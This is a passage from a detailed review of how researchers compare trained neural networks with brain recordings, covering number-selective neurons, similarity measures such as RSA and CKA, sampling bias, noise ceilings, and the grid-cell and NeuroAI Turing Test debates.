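where x is a compact description of the population's activity, u is the motion and colour input, A describes how activity changes by itself and B describes how the input enters. In one version, only A could differ between the motion and colour tasks, as in the 2013 explanation. In the other, only B could differ.

Both versions predicted conditions left out of the fitting about equally well, while a version in which neither A nor B could change did much worse. Both also reproduced the paths of population activity that Mante and colleagues had described. In the second version, irrelevant motion and colour inputs were on average 38 and 22 percent weaker than relevant ones. The earlier study had considered such input changes an unlikely explanation. The network did resemble the monkeys, but the resemblance did not show which mechanism the monkeys used.

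Comparisons with networks trained on 20 tasks show that recordings can sometimes separate one network from another. For each unit, researchers measured how much its response varied across stimuli in two tasks much like those of Mante and colleagues. If V₁ and V₂ are these variances, the measure

(V₁ − V₂) / (V₁ + V₂)

is 1 for a unit that varies only in the first task, −1 for a unit that varies only in the second and 0 for one that varies equally in both. In networks that learned all 20 tasks together, the units formed three groups, near −1, 0 and 1. The monkeys' recordings formed one broad group instead, as did most units in networks that learned the tasks one after another with protection for earlier learning. But networks in which only some connections could change gave a single group too, so the match does not establish that the monkeys' brains worked like the networks that learned in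 sequence.

### How training narrows the choice of networks

Many independently trained networks may resemble prefrontal cortex in the same way because their training method led them all to the same solution, so their agreement is not necessarily strong support for that solution. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 networks to add up one of two streams of input, depending on a cue. The networks started with different random weights, but all found essentially the same solution, in which activity settles along a line of stable states that stores the running total.

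Qian and Pehlevan then trained further networks with a penalty for activity that could be used to predict the first network's activity. These networks also learned the task, but used oscillating activity instead of stable states. The agreement among the 40 networks was therefore not evidence that the task has only one solution. Qian and Pehlevan also cite work by Pagan and colleagues (2025), in which a large set of trained networks covered only a small part of the range of solutions compatible with neural data.

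Biological constraints may help to choose among such solutions. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026), the same two researchers studied networks that must hold a value during a delay and then reproduce it. If the connection weights must be small, the best network holds the value in one persistent pattern of activity. If total activity must be small, the best network passes the value through a chain of patterns, and the signal carrying it grows just before the value must be reproduced.

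In the low-activity networks, the patterns with the largest changes in activity did not have the greatest influence on the output. Researchers had found a similar mismatch in recordings from premotor cortex, a frontal area that helps prepare movements. Networks that were robust to noise and kept their activity moderately low reproduced this mismatch best. The most visible responses in a tuning study may therefore not be the most important ones.

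Training networks to make an animal's mistakes is another way to narrow the choice. *Setting up for failure* (Radmard, Bays and Lengyel, 2025) fitted recurrent networks to the full range of responses in a visual memory task, including "swap errors", in which the subject typically reports the wrong remembered item. These networks predicted qualitative features of earlier recordings from macaques. Networks trained to do the task as well as possible, or fitted to only a few summary measures of behaviour, did not.

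### The case for comparing single neurons

Most of these studies compare whole populations, but single neurons can reveal differences that population summaries miss. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue that two simple constraints can shape single neurons so strongly that their tuning indicates the algorithm the brain uses. The constraints are that firing rates cannot be negative and that activity uses energy.

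Suppose two neurons represent two independent quantities, x and y, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. One neuron could fire in proportion to x and the other to y. Alternatively, both could mix the quantities, firing at rates of (x + y)/√2 and (x − y + 1)/√2. The added 1 keeps the second rate from becoming negative.

The unmixed and mixed pairs carry the same information, and the distance between the responses to any two stimuli is the same in each, so a summary based on those distances cannot distinguish them. But if energy use is the sum of the squared firing rates, it averages 0.67 for the unmixed pair and 1.17 for the mixed pair. A brain that saves energy should therefore use unmixed neurons in this case, and recordings from single neurons would show that it does.

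Whittington and Dorrell also give the example of place cells and grid cells, two kinds of neuron that help animals navigate. Place cells typically fire at one location and grid cells at many regularly spaced ones. The two populations look very similar in a common low-dimensional summary of their activity, but the single neurons are easy to tell apart, and this difference helped researchers work out that they have different functions. Whittington and Dorrell concede that the example is "slightly a straw man", since other population analyses would also separate the two.

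This is a good reason to keep studying tuning curves, but it supports the number comparison less. Researchers can infer an algorithm from tuning only if systems that work differently also have different tuning. Peaked number curves appear even in untrained networks, so the peak does not identify what a system has learned to do. Whittington and Dorrell write that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated" and that vision is harder because researchers often do not know the algorithm or even the task.

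A stricter single-neuron comparison would use each neuron's responses throughout a task. Researchers could record how the same prefrontal neuron responds to dots and numerals, to first and second displays, and during the delay and the decision, then test which networks contain units with the same combination of responses on new trials. An object-recognition network would probably fail, but researchers could use the test to compare recurrent networks trained in different ways on the monkeys' task.

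## Measures that compare whole populations

Pooled tuning curves leave out every unit that failed the selection test, and sorting the units guarantees that the curves peak. Researchers can avoid both problems by comparing the responses of all units and neurons at once and summarizing the comparison in a single score. But each score is unaffected by some differences between the two systems, so a high score is no evidence that those differences are absent.

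Population measures compare two tables of responses to the same stimuli, one from the network and one from the neurons. In the network's table, each row is a stimulus and each column is a unit, so xᵢₖ is the response of unit k to stimulus i. The neurons' table has the same stimuli as rows but can have a different number of columns.

### Four ways to compare two populations

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances between stimuli. In the network, the distance between stimuli i and j is

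d(i, j) = √( Σₖ (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)² )

which is large if the units respond very differently to the two. Sixteen numerosities form 120 pairs, so each system gives a list of 120 distances. The RSA score is the correlation between the two lists, often a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances.

RSA does not depend on which units carry the signal, on the overall scale of the responses or on rotation. For example, with two units, each stimulus can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the two responses. Rotating all the points about the origin changes both units' tuning curves but not the distances between the points. Some versions of RSA instead measure distance by the correlation between response patterns, and Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) note in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that rotation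 does affect those versions.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts by subtracting each unit's average response from its column. If X and Y are the resulting tables, the usual linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit and every neuron, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. CKA is also unaffected by rotation and overall scale, but unlike a rank correlation it depends on the relative sizes of the distances.

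Linear predictivity measures how well a weighted sum of the network's units predicts each neuron. For a neuron with responses yᵢ, the researcher finds the weights wₖ that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σₖ wₖxᵢₖ)² + λ · Σₖ wₖ²

The second term penalises large weights, because a regression with more units than stimuli could otherwise fit any neuron perfectly. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to new stimuli, averaged over neurons. In *Soft Matching Distance*, for example, Khosla and Williams (2023) fitted the weights on 70 percent of their images, chose λ with another 10 percent and tested on the remaining 20 percent.

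Linear predictivity stays the same under any reversible linear remixing of the network's units, including rotation and stretching, apart from the effect of the penalty. It measures only how well the network's units predict the neurons, not the reverse, so a network that contains the neurons' signals along with many others can still score highly.

One-to-one matching compares single units. It pairs each unit with a different neuron so that the average correlation between partners is as high as possible. This requires equal numbers of units and neurons, so Khosla and Williams generalised it to soft matching, in which a unit can be shared among several neurons:

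s = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ · rᵢⱼ

Here rᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i and neuron j across stimuli, and Pᵢⱼ is the weight of their match. All units have the same total weight, and so do all neurons. With the 3,601 selective units and 150 neurons of the 2019 study, each neuron would have to match the equivalent of 24 units. The score does not depend on the order of the units or on each unit's scale and baseline, but rotation changes it.

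A looser method, semi-matching, pairs each neuron with its best partner and leaves the other units unmatched, which favours large networks. Khosla and Williams give the example of two three-unit networks with nothing in common and a third network that contains all six units. Under semi-matching, each small network matches the large one perfectly. Soft matching gives a score of 0.5, because half of the large network has no counterpart. Choosing the best partner from many candidates also inflates the correlation by chance, so *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) describes choosing partners on one set of stimuli and measuring their correlation on another.

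### The same distances from different tuning curves

Suppose two units respond to displays of one to five dots, with A responding most to two dots and B to four. Rotating their responses by 45 degrees gives two new units, P and Q. Adding 4.2 to Q's responses keeps them from being negative and does not change the distances between the pair's responses to different numbers of dots.

| | 1 dot | 2 dots | 3 dots | 4 dots | 5 dots |
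|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | **7** | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 5 | **7** | 6 |
| P = (A + B)/√2 | 4.2 | 6.4 | **7.1** | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Q = (B − A)/√2 + 4.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 7.8 | **8.5** |

If A's responses to two stimuli differ by a and B's by b, the squared distance between the stimuli is a² + b². After the rotation it is

(a + b)²/2 + (b − a)²/2 = a² + b²

so every distance is the same as before. Two dots and four dots, for instance, are 7.1 apart in both pairs of units. Yet P prefers three dots, which neither A nor B did, and Q is monotonic.

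RSA and CKA give the two pairs a perfect score of 1. Linear predictivity does too if there is no noise and the penalty is negligible, because A and B are weighted sums of P and Q plus a constant. Only matching gives a lower score. The best pairing, A with P and B with Q, has an average correlation of 0.63.

Khosla and Williams found that image-recognition networks trained from different random weights had tuning curves more alike than their shared geometry required. When they rotated one network's responses step by step, the soft-matching score fell as the rotation increased. This happened in early and late layers, and even between networks with different designs or training images. A likely reason is that a network sets negative values to zero separately for each unit, so rotating the responses changes what later layers receive. The result matters for studies of single units, which would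 have little point if networks settled on arbitrary rotations of the same geometry.

Two systems can also have the same pooled curves but different distances. The earlier pair of invented units both prefer ten items but have second peaks at opposite ends of the range. For 2 items, their responses are 5 and 1, and for 18 items, they are 1 and 5. In a second population, both units have the average of those two curves. The pooled curves are identical, but the distance between 2 and 18 items is 5.7 in the first population and 0 in the second.

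Matching pooled curves therefore does not imply matching geometry, or vice versa. Pooled curves do not determine the geometry because pooling discards information. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, explain that a complete set of tuning curves does determine the geometry, although many different sets can produce the same one. Even a complete set of number curves determines only the distances between average responses to each number, not those between responses to individual images.

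### Changing the units without changing the scores

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tested how far a network's tuning can change before these scores change. They trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits and studied a layer of 800 units. They trained some networks only on the digit task. For the others, they added a training term that made units respond alike if they preferred the same digit and differently if they preferred different digits. Increasing the term's weight, λ, made the units more selective for one digit.

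To measure how the units were organised, the researchers reversed the usual picture. Instead of treating each stimulus as a point, they treated each unit as a point, with units that respond alike close together. They compared two such arrangements by their Gromov–Wasserstein distance:

GW = √( min over π of Σ (Cᵢᵢ′ − Dⱼⱼ′)² · πᵢⱼ · πᵢ′ⱼ′ )

Here C and D contain the distances between units in the two networks, π is a soft matching of their units, and the sum runs over all i, i′, j and j′. The distance is zero if the arrangements have the same shape. The researchers converted it to a similarity score with a maximum of 1.

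The table shows how the scores, measured against the ordinary network, changed as λ increased.

| λ | Accuracy | RSA | CKA | Similarity of unit organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 98.5% | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.943 |
| 10 | 98.4% | 0.968 | 0.982 | 0.466 |
| 50 | 98.3% | 0.897 | 0.936 | 0.284 |

The main comparison used 20 networks of each kind, with λ at 0 or 10. RSA was 0.958 for the ordinary networks and 0.961 for the specialised ones, and CKA was 0.976 for both. The Procrustes scores, 0.950 and 0.941, were based on rotating one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible. None of these differences was significant, but the similarity of unit organisation fell from 0.958 to 0.502.

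The specialised networks also relied on less overlapping sets of units to answer for different digits, and their units with the same preferred digit were more strongly connected. They were less accurate on heavily blurred digits, at 28.2 percent against 31.8 percent, but this evidence is weak because the difference was significant only when the researchers averaged over several levels of blur.

The experiment shows that RSA and CKA can miss a large change in tuning, but the digit task makes such a change easier to miss. Any network that classifies digits well responds similarly to images of the same digit, so the task determines much of the geometry. The scores also fell at the strongest setting. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that the added term changed both tuning sharpness and the connections, and that they have not tested their organisation measure against known differences between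 circuits.

### How few neurons can reproduce a score

Bertram and colleagues also compared small groups of neurons with the full populations they came from, using recordings of 1,139 neurons in the mouse retina and 630 in mouse visual cortex. With the best of several selection methods, about 5 percent of the neurons (57 in the retina and 31 in visual cortex) scored close to the maximum on all the measures. Randomly selected neurons scored nearly as high on RSA and CKA.

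The scores were substantially lower when the researchers chose the 5 percent of neurons that contributed least to the population's main direction of variation. A high score is also easier to reach with a subset than in a comparison between two animals or between an animal and a network, because the subset shares its neurons with the full population. The result still means that a good RSA or CKA score may depend on a small, unrepresentative part of a population.

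In a further test, they drew groups of about 100 neurons, either spread across the whole range of response types or concentrated in ten tight clusters. For the retina, the clustered groups left out many response types but had a slightly higher RSA score with the full population (0.95) than the spread-out groups (0.89).

The researchers conclude from 17 datasets that such scores are insensitive to this difference, but there are exceptions. In a network trained to predict mouse brain activity, RSA fell from 0.88 to 0.75 for the clustered groups. In one set of cortical recordings, the score of a classifier that labels each stimulus by its nearest neighbours fell from 0.80 to 0.20, though these figures are averages of only five runs, which varied widely.

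An earlier study of the same kind of network shows why it helps to look at both stimuli and units. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) found that the network's output units formed a smooth continuum of response types, as neurons in mouse visual cortex do. But many of the units responded only briefly to a stimulus, unlike the mouse neurons.

### Bias from small samples

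The formula for CKA gives misleading scores in small samples, and the error can go in either direction. With few stimuli and many units, even unrelated data score highly. For random responses to M stimuli from populations of N₁ and N₂ units, the expected score is about

1 / √( (1 + M/N₁) · (1 + M/N₂) )

With sixteen numerosities, 150 neurons and 3,601 network units, the expected uncorrected CKA between unrelated random responses is 0.95, so a score of 0.95 between the network and the monkeys would be no evidence of similarity.

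Murphy and colleagues demonstrated the problem with human brain scans and two image-recognition networks. Shuffling the brain responses so that they no longer matched the right images barely changed the uncorrected score. The standard correction, which leaves out the comparison of each stimulus with itself, brought the score for shuffled data down to zero. After this correction, only a small positive score remained for the correctly ordered scans, and none remained for magnetic recordings of brain activity. They recommend always reporting shuffled and random controls.

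This correction does not address the second bias, which comes from recording few neurons and makes CKA too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that the corrected score is approximately the true one multiplied by

1 / √( (1 + (γ₁ − 1)/N₁) · (1 + (γ₂ − 1)/N₂) )

where γ is the effective number of independent directions in which a population's responses vary. If two samples of 50 neurons come from the same population and γ is 51, they will score about 0.5 instead of 1. If γ is small, a few neurons are enough, which helps to explain the success of the 5 percent subsets.

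Chun and colleagues remove most of this bias by also leaving out the comparison of each neuron with itself. They tested their method on two separate groups of electrodes from the same brain area of the same monkey, which should score 1 on average. The usual versions of CKA scored well below 1, while theirs came close to 1 even with few electrodes.

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no correction can make CKA entirely unbiased. They also show that a related quantity, the average squared difference between two systems' centred tables of stimulus similarities, can be estimated without bias, though they do not recommend any single measure. This distance depends on the scale of the responses, so comparing spike counts with network outputs would require choosing a common scale.

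The variance of this estimate depends on

ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂

so adding neurons eventually stops helping if the stimuli are few, and the reverse. Xiong and colleagues therefore advise keeping the numbers of stimuli and neurons about equal. With sixteen numerosities, 150 neurons and 3,601 units, ε is 0.069, and doubling the number of neurons lowers it only to 0.066. With 160 different images it would be 0.013. The theory assumes a random sample of stimuli, which sixteen chosen numerosities are not, but more stimuli would clearly be worth more than more neurons. The existing recordings cannot supply them, because Nieder and Merten used new images in every session and the network saw different ones again.

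### The noise ceiling

Trial noise limits how well even a perfect model can score. The noise ceiling is the highest score that the variability of the data allows. Suppose a neuron's true average responses to different stimuli have a standard deviation of σₛ, its trial noise has a standard deviation of σₙ, and the experimenter averages n trials per stimulus. A model that knows the true averages exactly will have a correlation with the measured ones of about

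σₛ / √(σₛ² + σₙ²/n)

For a prefrontal neuron firing about ten spikes per trial, realistic values are three spikes for σₛ and four for σₙ. The ceiling is then 0.60 for single trials and 0.95 for averages of 16 trials. A model with a correlation of 0.57 therefore nearly reaches the ceiling for single trials but falls far short of it for 16-trial averages.

Another reference level is the similarity between animals. Chun and colleagues compared two monkeys that had seen the same photographs and found a corrected CKA of about 0.6 in V1 (the first visual area of the cortex), 0.45 in V4 (an intermediate area) and 0.3 in inferior temporal cortex (where neurons respond to whole objects). Two image-recognition networks also resembled inferior temporal cortex less than V1, but relative to the similarity between the monkeys, they matched all three areas about equally well.

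The choice of ceiling also matters for the number comparison. Comparing repeated trials from the same neurons would show how reliable the measured geometry is, and comparing two monkeys would show how much brains with the same training differ. Nasr and colleagues reported neither ceiling for their curves.

### What these measures have found for number

Researchers can use RSA to compare number with the visual properties that vary along with it. In *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to model unlabeled dot images. They averaged the networks' responses to each of 27 combinations of number, dot size and spacing, then correlated the distances between these averages with the differences in each property.

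After one pass through the training images, the network's distances correlated most strongly with differences in convex hull (0.69), followed by total perimeter (0.52) and number (0.51). After 200 passes, the correlations were 0.30, 0.33 and 0.33. Convex hull no longer had the strongest correlation, but the distances alone do not show that the network represents number in particular. In a regression on number, size and spacing, which varied independently, number had by far the largest weight at both stages. Averaged tuning curves cannot show the relative influence of these properties, because the selection rule discards units that respond to anything other than number. Testolin and colleagues compared the network with these properties and not with recorded neurons.

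Mistry and colleagues used a form of RSA to follow their network as it learned to name the number of dots. Before number training, the population in every layer responded almost identically to different numbers. After training, responses in the IPS layer differed clearly between numbers and were less similar for numbers further apart. This effect was stronger when the analysis included units that also responded to other properties of the image, another sign that units selective for number alone are not the only ones that encode it.

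Mistry and colleagues report that the effect of distance was more than twice as strong for the population (0.108) as for single units (0.041). The comparison is doubtful because the first figure is the rate at which the similarity between population responses falls with numerical distance, while the second is the rate at which a unit's preference for one number becomes more consistent.

They also drew a two-dimensional map in which the distances between the nine numbers approximate the distances between the population's responses to them. After training, the numbers formed an arch. One axis followed the size of the number, and the other followed its distance from the middle of the range. The researchers relate this to the way people use reference points on a number line. But the invented units A and B produce such an arch without a reference point. After rotation, Q rises with number and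 P is highest in the middle, so ordinary peaked tuning could explain the map.

Mistry and colleagues compared their network with monkey neurons using averaged curves, not RSA. A high RSA score would have been easy to obtain, because in almost any system that responds to number, the distance between two responses grows with the difference between the numbers. For example, a single unit whose responses to one through five dots are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 has an RSA score of 0.97 with the peaked pair A and B. A more demanding test would include several stimulus sets, so that a high score would also require the two systems to have similar distances between their responses to ten small dots and ten large dots.

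## Neural recordings as a benchmark: the case for and against

Since the mid-2010s, many neuroscientists have judged artificial networks by how well they match recordings from the brain. Supporters regard a good match as the best available sign that a network is a useful model of the brain. Critics reply that a match can arise for reasons that have little to do with how the brain works. The dispute is rarely about number, but its arguments also apply to number-selective units.

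### The case for predictive modelling

In the best-known early result, from 2014, Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues found that networks trained to name objects predicted the responses of neurons in higher visual cortex better than hand-designed features did. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, count this among the largest advances in the field.

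Supporters of using neural recordings as a benchmark point out that earlier models, built from features people find easy to interpret, have repeatedly predicted large neural populations poorly, from the monkey's primary visual cortex to the rodent's navigation system. A trained network instead acquires its features by learning a useful task. If it predicts neurons well, the task and the network's design become candidate explanations for what shaped that part of the brain. Researchers can also inspect every computation in a network, which they cannot do in an animal.

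Shared benchmarks make such results comparable. Brain-Score, which Schrimpf and colleagues launched in 2018, scores many networks against the same recordings. It first covered responses to still images in the ventral visual pathway, and its developers later added language areas.

For some years, networks that were better at recognising objects were usually also better at predicting neural responses, but this is no longer true. Feather and colleagues write that neural prediction scores have levelled off or even fallen, and that training on more images improves the match to human behaviour but apparently not to neurons. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, suggest that newer networks may be improving through solutions that brains do not use. Feather and colleagues find the plateau reassuring in one respect, because the scores should have kept rising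 if researchers had merely been tuning their networks to the benchmarks.

### Good predictions from the wrong features

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022) that a network can predict the brain well from features the brain does not use. This can happen because many features occur together in photographs. Animals shaped like cats nearly always have cat fur, so a network that relies on texture can predict the activity of a neuron that responds to shape.

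Suppose shape and texture have a correlation of 0.9 across the photographs in a benchmark. A network that represents only texture can then predict 81 percent of the variance of a noiseless neuron that responds only to shape. Testing on new photographs would not reveal this mistake, because shape and texture are correlated in those too. But if an experimenter makes images in which the two vary independently, the network predicts none of the neuron's variance.

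Feather and colleagues answer that a benchmark can include such controlled experiments. They also reject Malhotra and Bowers's more specific argument that networks predict inferior temporal cortex disproportionately well because they process image backgrounds. Neurons in this area do respond to properties other than the object's category, so a good model should predict those responses too.

This is a fair answer about backgrounds, but the general objection still applies to any benchmark that contains only photographs. Number research is less open to it because its stimulus sets are designed to separate number from area, density and dot size. A score averaged over all the images could still hide a failure on one set, so researchers need to report how well a model trained on some sets predicts responses to another.

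### Grid cells and the choices behind them

A network's designers can also build in the resemblance they later report. The most thoroughly argued case concerns grid cells, the navigation neurons whose firing locations form a triangular lattice. Neuroscientists think the brain uses them for path integration, which means tracking position from one's own movements. Several groups trained recurrent networks on path integration, found units with grid-like responses, and concluded that the task produces grid cells.

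Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested this by training more than 11,000 networks with different designs and settings. Most learned to estimate position to within 10 centimetres in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide, but few developed grid-like units. The criterion was lenient, since a network needed only one unit with a high enough grid score. The researchers had also concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before.

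Whether grids appeared depended mostly on how the network had to report its position. They appeared when each output had a peak surrounded by a ring of suppression, but only for particular versions of that shape. The network did not produce them when it gave coordinates or when its outputs imitated place cells with a simple bell-shaped response. In one search through 1,086 training runs with a general form of the peak-and-ring output, only one run produced better grids than the standard version, and two more runs with the same settings but different random starts did not.

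The chosen width of the outputs also determined the grid spacing. Rodents have several groups of grid cells with different spacings, but almost all the networks developed only one group. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that nobody would have predicted grid cells from these networks without already knowing that grid cells exist.

The defenders responded, and the critics replied again. Frey, Mathis and Mathis (2023), in *NeuroAI*, present the defenders' work as a theory of which constraints on a circuit lead to grid-like units, so the need for particular constraints is part of the explanation. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, call the need for fine-tuning "clearly not fatal", because the brain might use exactly those settings. They consider the shape of the model's outputs a more serious problem, because the outputs have a surrounding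 ring that real place cells lack. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* tested two of the theory's assumptions against place cell recordings and found that neither is likely to be true.

The argument has nonetheless led to some agreement. Dorrell and Whittington review models that must encode position accurately, update it from movement and stay within biological limits such as non-negative firing. With a suitable measure of accuracy, some of these models, including one that Schaeffer and colleagues later built, develop several groups of grid cells with different spacings, as the brain does. Researchers got there by changing one modelling choice at a time and requiring the models to match several properties of grid cells, not only the lattice.

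Matching tuning has not settled how grid cells work. Grid-like units in artificial networks apparently play a different role from the neurons they resemble. Researchers found that standard recurrent networks that had developed such units could still path-integrate without them. Other units, whose responses formed parallel bands, seemed to do the path integration. In mice, by contrast, a genetic change that disrupted grid cells but spared other spatial cells impaired path integration.

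The corresponding check for number is to vary features of the 2019 network, such as its inhibition between neighbouring units, its cutoff at zero and its training task, and see which ones the tuning depends on. Researchers have already shown that the tuning does not depend on training.

### Another brain as the yardstick

Most benchmarks rank networks without specifying what score would be high enough. Feather and colleagues propose a standard, the NeuroAI Turing Test, under which a model should resemble a brain as closely as one brain resembles another. It extends the original Turing test, which concerns only behaviour, to include internal responses.

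The researcher first chooses a measure M of the distance between two sets of responses to the same stimuli. If Xᵢ and Xⱼ are the responses of two animals and Xₘ those of the model, the researcher then collects two lists:

distances between animals: M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of animals

distances from the model: M(Xₘ, Xᵢ) for every animal

A statistical test compares the model's distances with the distances between animals. The model passes if the two sets do not differ significantly and its distances are not systematically larger. A model of a whole animal must pass on behaviour too, but researchers can test a model of a single brain area on neural responses alone.

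Judged against the agreement between animals, some models are closer to success than their raw scores suggest. Feather and colleagues report that the best networks reach about 90 percent of that agreement in monkey inferior temporal cortex and nearly 90 percent in mouse visual cortex. The best models fall far short in monkey dorsomedial frontal cortex, a frontal area but not the one with the number neurons.

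One worry is that the standard is too easy to meet, because noise makes brains look less alike than they are. Suppose two people's recorded responses each consist of a shared signal and an independent remainder, and the signal accounts for a share ρ of the variance. The correlation between the two people is then ρ. A noiseless model whose correlation with the shared signal is c will have a correlation of

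c · √ρ

with each person. It equals the agreement between people as soon as c = √ρ, which means that it captures only a share ρ of the variance in the shared signal. If ρ is 0.25, a model can miss three quarters of what the two brains have in common and still draw level with them.

Feather and colleagues recommend correcting the scores for trial noise, which removes part of this advantage. They regard the rest as a flaw in the data, which they would fix by recording more neurons, using more stimuli and repeating them more often. They also accept that a model may match a brain better than another brain does because the model resembles an average brain, without any individual's peculiarities.

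### Forty-seven models and ten brains

Höfling and colleagues used this measure to compare 47 vision models with functional MRI scans of 19 visual regions, from V1 to areas involved in recognising objects and motion. The scans came from ten people who had watched three-second video clips, seeing each of 1,000 training clips three times and each of 102 test clips ten times.

Twenty-six of the models shared a basic design and were trained on the same collection of indoor scenes, but they learned different tasks. The other 21 included networks trained to name objects, networks that learned from images or videos without labels, and CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with text. For each model and region, the researchers chose the best layer on the training clips and scored it on the test clips, using both RSA and linear prediction.

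V-JEPA 2, a family of models that learned from video without labels, had the highest scores overall. But in most regions several other models were "effectively equivalent" to the best one. Höfling and colleagues repeatedly resampled the ten people to calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for the best model's average score, and counted a model as equivalent if its average fell inside that interval. The tied models included some versions of CLIP and a model trained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes, which had little in common with V-JEPA 2 in design, data or task. The benchmark did separate some models, since the 26 trained on indoor scenes consistently scored lower than the rest.

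On linear prediction, the best models matched or exceeded the agreement between pairs of people in almost all regions, but that agreement is a low target. One of the V-JEPA 2 models had among the highest scores in V1, yet it explained only about 17 percent of the variance in V1's responses to the test clips. Höfling and colleagues also calculated how well the average of nine people predicts the tenth. This target is substantially higher because averaging removes much of the individual noise, and they suggest it may be more meaningful.

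Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gave a less favorable result. The largest V-JEPA 2 model reached 30 to 86 percent of the agreement between pairs of people, depending on the brain region.

To separate the tied models, the researchers looked at how each brain region relates to the others. They compared V1 in one person with all 19 regions in another and called the resulting list of 19 scores an alignment pattern. They did the same for every other region. A layer that resembles V1 should produce a similar pattern when compared with the same 19 regions, and the correlation between the two patterns measures how similar they are. The following invented example uses only four regions.

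| Compared with | V1 | V2 | V4 | MT | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 of another person | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | |
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.45 |

Both models score 0.9 for V1, so an ordinary benchmark would rank them equally. But Model B matches the later areas V4 and MT just as well, whereas V1 does not. Model B probably contains a broad mixture of features that a fitted readout can use to predict responses in almost any visual area.

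In the real data, each region's pattern was highly consistent from person to person and differed from those of other regions. As an independent check, Höfling and colleagues compared the patterns with the density of nerve-fibre connections between regions, averaged over 1,065 other people. The patterns and the connection densities were more similar than expected by chance in six of the 19 regions, so the anatomical data support only some of the patterns.

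Every model reproduced the patterns less well than other people's brains did. The models with the highest ordinary scores were often not the best on patterns, and the V-JEPA models did poorly for most regions. For most regions, few models were tied for best on both criteria.

This is good evidence that the ordinary scores had missed real differences between models. The meaning of the best pattern scores is less clear, since a model can be the best of 47 and still differ greatly from the brain. The main analysis also used RSA on scans, in which each measurement combines the activity of many neurons, and it averaged each model's responses over each three-second clip. A model could fail because of these steps or because it processes videos differently from people.

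### Whether more data would break the ties

Defenders of benchmarks can accept that different models score alike and argue for harder benchmarks. Feather and colleagues appeal to what Cao and Yamins call the contravariance principle. Hard tasks have fewer solutions than easy ones, so two systems that both solve a hard task are more likely to solve it in the same way. More demanding stimuli should therefore distinguish models that score alike on simple ones.

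More data of the same kind may not be enough to identify the right model. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether a benchmark can identify the right model when it is known to be among the candidates. They used 20 vision models and 4.5 million human judgments of which of three pictures was the odd one out. They fitted each model to the judgments with a linear transformation and added randomness until its choices were as variable as people's. They then generated artificial judgments from one model at a time, refitted all 20 models to these judgments, and checked whether the model that had generated them predicted them best.

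With millions of artificial judgments, the method succeeded less than 80 percent of the time. Guessing would succeed 5 percent of the time, so the method is informative, but its errors systematically favoured some models over others. The main cause was the flexible fitting, which changed the distances between pictures within each model, making different models more alike. The data were judgments, not neural recordings, but the standard method for predicting neurons also fits a linear transformation.

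Some measures cannot distinguish certain models however much data there is. Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, simulated a brain that represents five properties of an object, two for position and one each for size, orientation and colour. One model kept only the position properties and the other only the remaining three, so they shared none. Both scored 0.99 on a measure that takes the highest correlation between any weighted sum of the model's responses and any weighted sum of the brain's. Linear prediction did distinguish the models, with scores of 0.55 and 0.71, but these scores do not show which properties each model lacked. Testing one property at a time did show this. For number, the equivalent test is to measure how each system's responses change when only the number of dots changes, and then when only their size does.

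### What the standard would require for number neurons

The existing monkey data cannot support the test that Feather and colleagues propose. Nieder and Merten recorded from two monkeys, which gives one distance between animals and two distances from the model. A rank test on three values cannot give a two-sided p value below 0.67, so every network would pass. With three monkeys the minimum is 0.10. The p value can fall below 0.05 only with at least four monkeys, which give six distances between animals and four from the model. Even that estimate is optimistic, because distances that involve the same monkey are not independent.

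The monkeys would also need similar training. Adding monkeys that had never learned number would increase the differences between animals, making it easier for a network to pass. The network and all the monkeys would have to see the same images.

One part of the test would compare pooled tuning curves by their root-mean-square difference, first between two monkeys and then between the network and each monkey. Suppose each monkey contributed 75 of the 150 selective neurons, or about five per curve, and that away from the peak single neurons scatter around the pooled curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. Two monkeys with identical true curves would then typically differ by

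0.3 · √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.19

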